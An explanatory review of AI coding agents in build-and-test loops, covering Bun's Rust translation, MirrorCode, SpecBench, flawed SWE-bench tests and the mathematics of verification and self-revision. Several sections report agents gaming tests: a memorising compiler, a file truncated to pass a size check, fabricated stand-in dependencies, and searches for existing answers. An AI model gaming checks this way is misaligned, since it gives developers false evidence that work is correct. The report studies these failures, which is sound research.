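By July, the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs that were still reproducible in the last Zig version, though some of those fixes came after the translation. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, the Zig version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the Rust version 609. Anthropic has used the Rust version in Claude Code since 17 June. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program on his computer.

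Sumner also lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one of Bun's assertions, which are checks that something is true, also updated a list of files. Zig runs the code inside such an assertion in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent runs it only in the debugging version. The agents' translation therefore worked for developers, but the released version never updated the list, and a feature for reloading web pages sometimes broke.

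In another case, an agent used 64 as a placeholder where the original had 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

Both errors got past the reviewing agents and almost 1.4 million checks. Nineteen regressions is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original program. That is impressive for a translation done in 11 days, but the figure includes only faults found by July. Since the merge, Sumner's team has run 11 rounds of security review and tested Bun's parsers with 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Rust's protection is incomplete, because about 4% of the code is marked "unsafe", where the compiler leaves some checks to the programmer.

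### Rebuilding programs without seeing their code

Carlini and Sumner both stepped in when their agents went wrong. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark released in June 2026, tests what agents can build without such help. Epoch AI developed it with METR, which measures what AI systems can do. It has 25 programs, including tools for compressing files, analysing code and studying evolutionary trees. For each one, an agent must write a program that behaves exactly like the original without seeing the original's code.

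The agent can read the documentation and run the original program on any input, so it can check the expected output at any time. It can also run its own version against a set of visible tests any number of times. It has no internet access.

Epoch AI grades the result by comparing what the two programs print on hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the output has to match exactly. It hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agent, because an agent that could see every test could write a table of the right answers. It runs the grading in a separate environment without the original program, so the agent's version can't call it. The C compiler's use of GCC for 16-bit code would fail under this arrangement. Epoch AI also told some agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded.

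An agent solves a task only if its program passes every test, which is a demanding standard. A program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,001 tests would have only about a 14% chance of passing them all.

The benchmark's best-known result falls just short of that standard. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line program for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed all but one of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command. Epoch AI considers them near-perfect, but they don't count as solutions.

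Clark (2026) quotes the benchmark paper's overall results in *The bitter lesson for robotics, AIs complete week-long programming tasks*. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run passed every test, and for four more, at least one passed over 99%. Agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives solve rates of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Runs that failed usually passed at least 90% of the tests. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

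The two accounts seem to disagree about the largest programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of them, but in the passage Clark quotes, Opus 4.7 successfully reimplemented pkl, a 61,000-line configuration language. The paper also describes gotree as successfully reimplemented, so it may use the phrase for near-perfect versions, and the pkl version may also have failed a few tests.

Nobody has put these rebuilt programs to everyday use, so there is no record of their faults as there is for Bun. The held-out tests can reveal some faults, but they come from the same collection as the visible tests and may have the same gaps. The models may also have seen the original code during training. Agents rebuilt several programs for which Epoch AI found no sign of memorisation, and failed on others for which it found signs. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation does not explain most of the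 results, but can't rule out that it helped.

| | C compiler | Bun | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the right answers | Test suites, existing programs and GCC | Bun's own test suite | The original program |
| What people did during the work | Wrote and improved the tests | Watched the agents and changed their instructions | Nothing |
| Time and cost | Two weeks, just under $20,000 | 11 days, about $165,000 | 14 hours and $251 for gotree |
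| Result | Builds Linux, with some help from GCC | Passed all tests on six versions | 17 of 25 programs solved at least once |
| Faults | Slow output, frequent regressions | 19 known regressions, all fixed | Failed runs usually passed at least 90% of tests |

### What the successes prove

The compiler and Bun show that agents can build very large programs with objective checks, but not how often such projects succeed. People are more likely to write about a project that worked, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed without being reported. These two projects also had unusual advantages. Sumner had created Bun and knew it thoroughly, and few developers can spend $165,000 on computing in 11 days.

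MirrorCode is better evidence about success rates because it includes the failures. Every agent failed on every run for eight of its 25 programs. But Epoch AI could include only programs whose output a computer can compare exactly, which excludes a lot of software.

All three projects also started with a working example: GCC, the Zig version of Bun, or the original programs in MirrorCode. Their developers had already decided what the software should do in thousands of cases. A team designing a new product has to make those decisions itself, without an existing program to consult, so the projects are much stronger evidence about rebuilding software than about designing new software.

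It is also hard to say how much of the success was due to the checks. Each project combined a strong model, a large budget and a good check, and two also had an expert involved. Earlier models failed at the C compiler project, so good tests can't make up for a model that is too weak. Opus 4.6 got stuck on the kernel until Carlini changed how he tested it, which suggests that the form of the check mattered. But this was one project, and nobody ran a second team of agents without GCC to see whether they would have succeeded anyway.

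### With and without running the code

A fairer test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without feedback from running code, and would separate the value of the feedback from the value of simply trying again. *Trace2Eval* (2026) does this for written feedback. Coding agents started from the same first version and made a second pass with either the original request alone or the request plus a list of weaknesses from a grading rubric. Agents that received only the request still improved their average score in every setup, though feedback added more. Some of the improvement a developer sees after a round of testing would therefore probably have happened without the tests.

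A small experiment in *Interaction Scaling* (2026) comes closer to the build-and-test loop. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 15 hard programming tasks, and the same model reviewed them. The experimenters varied what the reviewer could see, which in one version included the output of a linter, a tool that looks for likely mistakes without running the code.

| What the reviewer saw | Solved before review | Solved after review | Average rounds |
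|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 10 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 2.07 |
| Code and linter output | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 2.07 |
| Code and errors from running tests | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 1.53 |

The reviewer that saw test errors reached the highest final score, but by only one task, and each row is a single run. It also started one task ahead of the reviewer that saw only code, so both gained three. The difference in token use was clearer. The model used about 2,600 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) per task with test errors and about 7,100 without them.

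Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, report a much larger experiment. They gave three coding agents 200 real bug reports from SWE-bench and let them run code to different degrees. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with a smaller Qwen model. Each agent attempted every bug under five conditions, which makes 3,000 attempts:

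- no running of tests or project code
- a budget of one test run
- a budget of three test runs
- unlimited runs, with a reminder that each one has a cost
- unlimited runs, with no reminder

In the first condition, the experimenters told the agents not to run tests and left out the software the projects needed, so an agent that tried anyway got nothing useful. The agents could still read and search the code and run simple Python commands. In every condition, the experimenters used the benchmark's own tests to determine whether the final repair worked.

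Running code made almost no difference to how many bugs the agents fixed. Claude Code fixed 63% without running code and 64% with unlimited runs. Across Claude Code and Codex together, the gap was 1.25 percentage points, or five of 400 attempts, which could easily be chance. OpenCode fixed 10% either way. Without test runs, Claude Code used 56% fewer tokens and finished in about half the time.

The tasks were very different from Carlini's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Claude Code and Codex often had nothing left to do after the first round. Between 54% and 66% of their attempts involved only one edit, whether or not they could run code. Even without running anything, they found the right part of the program more than 95% of the time.

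Models can also predict what short programs will do. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes a system called QualityFlow in which a model imagines running the code step by step. On the short Python problems in MBPP, it predicted test results with over 98% precision and recall, so it raised few false alarms and missed few real cases. An agent that can do this learns little from running the program. It seems very unlikely that any current model could read 100,000 lines of compiler code and predict whether the resulting Linux kernel would start. None of these experiments removed the tests from a project of that size, so the evidence that tests matter there still comes mainly from Carlini's and Sumner's accounts.

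The tests were also weaker than Carlini's. The agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment could not see the tests that would grade their work, so they chose or wrote their own. Among the failed attempts by Claude Code and Codex, between 81% and 100% had passed the agent's own tests. This figure leaves out any wrong drafts that the tests caught and the agent then fixed, so it is not quite the false acceptance rate, ρ0. But such fixes must have been rare, or the agents that could run code would have fixed noticeably more bugs.

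By contrast, only 11% of OpenCode's failed attempts had passed its own tests. It usually had evidence that something was wrong and kept trying, but the smaller model could not find the fix.

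## When the software passes its tests but fails the task

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a loop that relied on the agents' own tests would have accepted most of the failed repairs by Claude Code and Codex. The share of accepted work that is wrong depends on both the false acceptance rate, ρ0, and the success rate per attempt, p. When p is low, even a strict verifier can accept more wrong work than right.

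### A strict verifier and a weak agent

Suppose the British office's developer writes much better tests, which pass every correct date parser and only 5% of the wrong ones. If an agent gets the parser right 10% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 100 right parsers and 900 wrong ones. The tests accept all 100 right parsers and 45 of the wrong ones, so 45 of the 145 accepted parsers, or 31%, are wrong. If the agent is right only 1% of the time, the figure is 83%. In general, when right work always passes, the share of accepted work that is wrong is

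(1 − p)ρ0 / (p + (1 − p)ρ0)

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Wrong share at ρ0 = 1% | Wrong share at ρ0 = 5% | Wrong share at ρ0 = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 20% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 31% | 69% |
| 1% | 50% | 83% | 96% |

To keep the wrong share at 5%, the developer needs a ρ0 of about 0.6% when p is 10% and about 0.05% when p is 1%. So a task ten times harder for the agent needs tests roughly ten times stricter.

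If attempts are independent, making more of them doesn't change the chance that an accepted parser is wrong. With p at 10% and ρ0 at 5%, the chance that the tests accept something is 14.5% after one attempt, 79% after ten and 99% after thirty. In each case, 31% of accepted parsers are wrong. After thirty attempts, the developer has a correct parser 68% of the time. With a verifier that made no errors, that would be 96%.

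*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses this limit to argue that a weak model often can't match a strong one by making more attempts. If 69% of the weak model's accepted solutions are correct, the weak model can never match one that is correct 75% of the time on a single attempt.

They tested the idea on HumanEval and MBPP. They had models attempt each problem at least 50 times, then ran a much larger set of tests on the programs that had passed the original ones. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the larger set more often, and several models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals, so 2.5 became 2. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

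Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the problems less well and so write more fragile code. The formula gives a simpler explanation. Even if the tests caught the same proportion of every model's errors, a larger share of a weaker model's passing programs would be wrong because it makes more errors. Their comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Later attempts are worse

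The wrong share stays constant for a single task, but across tasks of unequal difficulty it rises with each attempt. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with figures for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HumanEval. The model solves 58% of the tasks with p = 0.87 and the other 42% with p = 0.13, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. With those figures, the first four attempts add the following:

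| Attempt | Tasks that gain a right program | Tasks that gain a wrong program | Wrong share of new acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

After two attempts, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard ones, where the tests accept about five wrong programs for every three right ones.

The best number of attempts is therefore small even if computing is free. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, the developer shouldn't use this agent with these tests at all. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments with real programs, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four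 Llama and Code Llama models.

The analysis so far assumes that ρ0 is fixed. In a build-and-test loop, feedback may raise p, which lowers the wrong share. But the agent may also use the feedback to produce work that fits the tests and little else, which makes the tests worse at catching its errors. Finding out which effect is larger requires measurement.

### How much accepted work is wrong

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. The solutions came from recent models, including Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An AI agent compared each solution with its task description and wrote new tests for requirements that the solution might violate. It kept only tests that the benchmark's reference solution passed. Another agent then discarded tests of anything the description didn't require.

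Of the 4,487 accepted solutions, 1,545 failed at least one of the remaining tests, so 34.4% were wrong. The overall success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. One task required a program to save compressed data, and a test checked that one file was smaller than another. An agent wrote code that cut off the end of the file. The file passed the size test, but nobody could have decompressed it.

These figures also give a rough estimate of ρ0. The benchmarks' own tests had rejected another 4,375 attempts. If all of those were wrong, there were 5,920 wrong attempts in total and the tests accepted 26% of them. That is five times the rate in the date parser example, even though the benchmarks' makers had mostly set out to write strong tests.

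The audit has its own errors. AI agents wrote and judged the new tests, so some of the 1,545 verdicts may depend on a debatable reading of the task, and the tests may have missed other faults. The method also needs a reference solution, which a developer building something new doesn't have. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version on three of the benchmarks. They audited a random sample of solutions and ran the resulting tests on every other solution to the same task. This found 72.4% of the wrong solutions that the full audit had found, at 15.4% of the cost.

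### Features that work only separately

SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, measures the same problem on much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel, with reference versions of 1,500 and 110,000 lines. On average, a task has 59 visible tests of single features and 93 held-out tests that combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test might do both in one query.

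The experiment included about 2,000 runs by Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. All the models scored close to 100% on the visible tests but often scored far lower on the held-out tests. The gap for Claude Code was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the experimenters organised its search.

Larger programs had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But the trend has an R² of 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

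They attribute the trend to the growing number of ways features can interact. A program with ten features has 45 pairs of features, and one with a hundred has 4,950. But larger tasks also had fewer visible tests per line of code. The smallest tasks had 53 visible tests on average for 5,100 lines, and the largest had 54 for 45,600 lines, about a ninth as many per line. Part of the trend may therefore come from thinner testing, which a developer can address.

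### More rounds and richer tests

Longer runs didn't close the gap, which suggests that it didn't exist only because the agents hadn't finished. For Codex and Claude Code, the gap grew in later rounds, and the worst cases lasted throughout the search.

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of organising the rounds and found that none was reliably better than the others. Linear is Huntley's loop. Autoresearch, by Andrej Karpathy, adds a rule to keep the best version so far. AIDE, a tree search, branches from the versions with the highest visible scores. Codex had its best held-out scores with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, but OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

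Choosing the program that scores highest on the visible tests can discard better work, as it did with the date parser. On the C compiler task, Codex wrote a program that looked up memorised answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose it over a real compiler that had passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

An earlier experiment by the same team found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of one piece of code on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of a whole training run that used it. The share of tasks where the visible score improved exceeded the share where the hidden score improved by 26 percentage points after ten rounds and by 58 after a hundred. Some of these cases may have been innocent, because doubling the speed of code that takes up 1%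 of a training run saves only 0.5% of the total time, which is easy to miss.

In that experiment, the team also had agents review their own work for signs of gaming whenever the visible score improved. This reduced the share of tasks with gains in the visible score but no real gains from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics code. On a set of algorithm problems, however, it raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%, so self-review evidently can't replace a better check.

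Adding better tests had mixed results too. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 when the agent could also run tests that combined features. That task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. When the agent had more tests, the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

### The C compiler on outside tests

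Zhao and colleagues also ran SpecBench's C compiler tests on the compiler that Carlini's agents had built. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. This 14.5-point gap is much smaller than the median gap of 55 points for agents that attempted the same task with AIDE.

In nearly all of the 50 held-out failures, Carlini's compiler silently accepted a program it should have rejected. Sixty-one of the tests contain programs with a mistake, such as giving three values to a function that takes two, and the compiler accepted most of them. It rarely failed on valid programs, so a programmer who used it would get working software from correct code but little help in finding errors.

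The score of 83.3% probably overstates how well the compiler does on new tests. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 come from the GCC torture suite, a collection of difficult C programs that Carlini's agents had already used. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed 99 of the other 149, or 66%.

The two accounts of the project also differ. Zhao and colleagues describe a compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude built under continuous human supervision, entirely against the torture suite. They report that it passes the whole suite. Carlini describes a compiler of 100,000 lines, built without active human intervention and checked against several test suites, real programs and GCC. He reports a 99% pass rate on most suites, including the torture suite. He planned to let the agents continue after his post, which could explain the extra lines.

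Zhao and colleagues use the compiler to argue that the gap persists even under careful human guidance. But Carlini supervised the tests, not the coding, so his project is weak evidence about what closer supervision would achieve. It is better evidence that agents can miss a whole requirement if nobody tests for it.

### Gaming the tests or failing at the task

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between visible and held-out scores the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking usually means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, as the memorising compiler did. But such deliberate tricks were rare in SpecBench. Far more often, the agent had missed unusual cases or built features that worked separately but failed together, and Zhao and colleagues write that it didn't do this deliberately.

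Lack of ability could produce the same numbers. Suppose an agent builds a database in which every feature works alone, but any two features have only a 90% chance of working together. A query with four features involves six pairs, so it has about a 53% chance of working if the pairs are independent. The agent would have a gap of about 47 points between single-feature tests and four-feature queries without having gamed anything.

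All the models score nearly 100% on the visible tests, so the gap between their visible and held-out scores is little more than the failure rate on the held-out tests. Weaker models have larger gaps, as we would expect if the held-out tests were simply harder. When better tests did not change the gap, the agents probably could not make the features work together even when they knew they had to.

The SQL database result suggests that missing feedback also matters. Once the agent could test combined queries, it got enough of them working to pass three more tests, which suggests it had been able to write that code but had lacked a reason to. So the gap comes from both missing ability and missing feedback, and the mix varies by task. To separate them, an experimenter could have agents build the same programs without any visible tests. If held-out scores stayed the same, the visible tests would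 not have misdirected the agents' work. SpecBench can't make this comparison because it always gives agents at least the single-feature tests.

Zhao and colleagues work for Weco AI, and three of the four helped create AIDE. The results don't obviously favour AIDE, since it selected the memorising compiler and produced OpenCode's largest gap.

The cause makes little difference to a developer deciding whether to release a program, because the program fails either way. The cause does affect the remedy, because stricter monitoring can catch an agent that stores the answers but won't help one that doesn't know how to build a database.

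### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also fail work that is right. Stroebl and colleagues consider this less serious, because the agent can try again until a right answer passes. But false rejections also raise the wrong share, since they remove right work from the accepted pile and leave the wrong work in it. With a false rejection rate of ρ1, the share becomes

(1 − p)ρ0 / (p(1 − ρ1) + (1 − p)ρ0)

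If the tests for the date parser rejected half of the correct parsers, the share of passing parsers that are wrong would rise from 31% to 47% at p = 10% and ρ0 = 5%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 of the 500 problems in a popular benchmark of real software repairs. OpenAI's o3 model had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed.

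In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so any repair without that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one original repair had fixed three faults, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

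Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. On one of them, it remembered the software's release notes, which mentioned the parameter that the tests required. OpenAI also got its own models and those from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of the benchmark's problems or solutions from memory. When a test rejects most correct work, passing it may therefore show that the model has seen the answer before.

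OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but it has since audited that benchmark too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An audit by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human engineers found 249.

Some of those tasks reject correct work, but others accept incorrect work because their tests cover too little. The engineers named weak coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents named it in only 4.1% in their audit. By then the best models had scored 80.3%. If 27% to 34% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed some of them, amounting to 8% to 14% of the benchmark even if it solved every sound task.

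Flawed tests complicate some of the evidence about loops. Lin and colleagues used SWE-bench's tests to decide which repairs had failed, so some repairs that passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's may have been correct. Yao and colleagues found that wrong solutions had passed the tests in five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. A score on either of these can be too high for some tasks and too low for others, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct it.

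### Looking for a way around the work

Some agents do try to avoid the task. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to get existing software running. When a required component was missing, some wrote a stand-in for it, and the tests passed only because of the stand-in. Telling the agents not to do this made it less common but did not stop it.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, looked for another kind of shortcut. Eight models from Chinese developers attempted 20 fixes to large open-source projects, three times each, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a comparison. Gui had removed the published fixes from the agents' environment and blocked internet access. Nearly all the models still searched for an existing answer when they got stuck, mostly on harder tasks. None did so on two of the simplest tasks, such as correcting an email address in a copyright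 notice. Opus 4.8 almost never searched for existing answers.

The study counts attempts to find the answer, none of which could have succeeded. Some of these may be ordinary work, because programmers also check what software a computer has installed. Gui accepts that explanation for one task. The agents could read files but not change them, so they could not test a repair, which may have encouraged them to search. Gui also judged difficulty by how much a task's results varied between runs, but this variation is low for impossible tasks as well as easy ones.

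The study has one author, uses 20 tasks chosen to be hard, and includes no GPT models, so it can't show how common the behaviour is in everyday use. But the result for Opus 4.8 suggests that a capable model need not behave this way. Gui thinks the other models learned the behaviour from training tasks in which they could access the answer, though the experiment did not examine their training.

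## When checking and repair both make mistakes, and when to stop

Once a loop has accepted a correct program and stopped, the agent can't break it. But a loop may keep revising a correct program because the verifier wrongly rejected it or because the developer asked for a fixed number of rounds. Whether more rounds help or harm depends on the repair rate, α, and the damage rate, β.

### Where constant revision leads

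Suppose the British office has 100 agents, each with its own date parser, and 40 of the parsers are right. In every round, all 100 agents revise their parsers without checking them first. A revision fixes a wrong parser 30% of the time and breaks a right one 10% of the time, so α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. In the first round, the agents break four of the 40 right parsers and fix 18 of the 60 wrong ones, which leaves 54 right. In general, if Q(t) is the share of parsers that are right after t rounds,

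Q(t+1) = Q(t)(1 − β) + (1 − Q(t))α

Here Q(t)(1 − β) is the share that was right and stayed right after the revision, and (1 − Q(t))α is the share that was wrong and got fixed.

The share stops changing when the agents break as many parsers as they fix, so that Qβ = (1 − Q)α. Solving for Q gives the limit

Q* = α/(α + β)

which is 75% here. An office that started with 90 right parsers would end up at the same level, because in the first round its agents would break nine parsers and fix only three.

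| Rounds of revision | Right, starting from 40% | Right, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 67.4% | 78.2% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| 10 | 74.8% | 75.1% |

After t rounds, the distance from the limit is (1 − α − β)<sup>t</sup> times its starting value. In this example it shrinks by 40% per round, so the starting share soon makes almost no difference.

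The overall share of correct parsers settles at 75%, but the agents still break seven or eight correct parsers in an average round and fix as many wrong ones. If the office picked one parser after 20 rounds, it would have a 75% chance of getting a correct one, and another round could still break or fix that parser.

When β is zero, the limit is 100%, because right work is then an absorbing state.

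The same arithmetic works for the features of a single large program. Suppose a program has 1,000 features, and in each round the agent repairs 30% of the broken ones but breaks 1% of the working ones. The share of working features levels off at 0.3/0.31, or 96.8%. At that point about 32 features are broken, and in each round the agent repairs about ten and breaks about ten others. Carlini's compiler levelled off while new features and fixes kept breaking old ones, which fits the model, although nobody measured α or β for it. Blocking every change that fails an existing test would lower β, but only for the features that have tests.

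A developer usually sees how much work passes the verifier, not how much is correct. The pass rate is Q(1 − ρ1) + (1 − Q)ρ0. If the verifier is better than chance and its error rates stay the same, the pass rate can rise only when Q rises. But revision can change the error rates. Suppose 70% of the parsers are correct, and the tests pass all of those and 10% of the wrong ones, for a pass rate of 73%. Several rounds later, only 60% are correct, but the agents have fitted the wrong ones more closely to the tests, and half of them now pass. The pass rate has risen to 80% even though fewer parsers are correct.

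### How well the model fits

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach the same limit in different notation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Their confidence level, CL, equals 1 − β, the chance that a model keeps a right answer when it revises. Their critique score, CS, equals α, the chance that it corrects a wrong answer. Their limit, CS/(1 − CL + CS), is therefore α/(α + β).

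They tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and on eight datasets that ranged from yes/no questions to short programs. For five rounds, they asked the model each question again and showed it only its latest answer. They measured CL and CS in one round of revision and used them to predict the whole accuracy curve. The predicted and measured curves matched closely when plotted together.

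In another experiment, Yang and colleagues chose the Llama model's first answers so that 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of them were right. Its accuracy settled at the same level every time. A model that starts above this level gets worse, so the level is an upper bound, as they call it, only for a model that starts below it.

They also simulated a perfect verifier by stopping work on each question as soon as the model got it right. Accuracy then rose towards 100%, following 1 − (1 − CS)<sup>t</sup>(1 − Acc<sub>0</sub>), where Acc<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy of the first answers. This is the formula for repeated attempts, with the repair rate, CS, as the chance of success on each retry.

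The match is good evidence for the model when each revision depends only on the latest answer, as it did here. A coding agent usually also sees test results and the history of its own edits, which may change α and β from round to round. Yang and colleagues did not test revision with outside feedback.

### Models that revise their own answers

In a 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models asked to reconsider their reasoning without outside feedback could end up with fewer right answers. Later researchers have weighed repairs against damage, because the same model can correct some answers and spoil others.

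Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both kinds of change in 29 models that anyone can download. Each model answered questions and then revised its answers once, with no new information. The questions came from BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

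The table gives four of the results, together with the limit that each pair of rates implies.

| Model and task | Right before | Repair rate | Damage rate | α/(α + β) | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | 86.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | 87.6% |
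| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% |

The two Llama models repaired wrong answers at the same rate. The larger one damaged right answers much less often, but only it lost accuracy, because it started with 89.3% of its answers right, above its limit of 87%. It damaged 159 of its 2,921 right answers and repaired 122 of its 349 wrong ones. As models improve, a revision step that used to help can therefore start to do harm, even if its damage rate falls.

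The smaller model's gain of more than 25 points should be read with some caution, because its first score was only 17.4%. In Meir and colleagues' experiment, a Llama model of the same size solved 81% of grade-school mathematics problems in one round. The gap may partly reflect how Zhang asked for the first answers. If so, the second pass could have helped simply by giving the model another chance to do the calculation.

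The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers, ranging from strong encouragement to keep an answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and pushing the models to change their answers added more new errors than corrections.

Zhang also trained a classifier to decide, from the first answer alone, whether a revision was worth making. For one Qwen model on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only when the classifier recommended it raised accuracy to 86.0%. For another Qwen model on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising only when the classifier recommended it eliminated the entire gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because not all the records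 show that the classifiers' training and test questions were separate. The study also didn't test the strongest commercial models, so it doesn't measure how often they make their own answers worse.

Self-revision can work better when a model revises many answers and then takes a vote. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had small models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem, put each solution through four rounds of criticism and correction, and then chose the most common final answer. On the MATH500 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.0% this way, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrevised solutions. A larger Qwen model trained for mathematics gained much less, from 79.0% to 81.6%.

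Individual corrections were still unreliable, but voting cancelled many of the errors. Wrong revisions often give different numbers, while correct solutions all give the same one, so the correct answer can win even if most of the solutions are wrong. Voting on programs is harder because two correct programs rarely have the same code.

Criticism accounted for little of the gain. When Bilal and colleagues removed the criticism step, the small model still scored 55.6%. The revised solutions also took about 13 times as many model calls as the unrevised ones, and the researchers did not give ordinary voting the same amount of computing. Much of the improvement may therefore come from extra reasoning, not from finding mistakes.

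### A rule for revising again

A loop with a verifier can use its verdicts to decide which work to revise. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* sets out a rule that uses all four error rates: α and β for the agent, and the false acceptance rate, ρ0, and false rejection rate, ρ1, for the verifier. Let b be the probability that the current work is right, given every verdict so far. One more revision changes the chance of having right work by

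(1 − b)α − bβ

This is the chance of repairing wrong work minus the chance of damaging right work. It is positive only when b is below α/(α + β), so the limit from the first model is also the point to stop.

For the date parser, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the rule is to revise while b is below 75%. Suppose 60% of first drafts are correct, and a model that reviews them rejects 20% of correct parsers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Of 100 drafts, it accepts 48 correct parsers and 12 wrong ones, so an accepted draft is correct 80% of the time and the agent should stop. It rejects 12 correct parsers and 28 wrong ones, so a rejected draft is correct only 30% of the time and the agent should revise it.

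After that revision, the chance that the parser is right is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 48%. If the reviewer now accepts it, the chance rises to 71%. That is still below the 75% needed to stop, so the parser is revised again under the rule. Revision would have stopped if the reviewer had accepted the first draft, but now the earlier rejection still counts as evidence.

The threshold depends only on the agent's rates. If revisions damaged right parsers 60% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would fall to 33%, and the agent should leave most drafts alone. The verifier's rates determine how much each verdict changes b. If the verifier accepts right and wrong work equally often, its verdicts do not change b, however many the loop collects.

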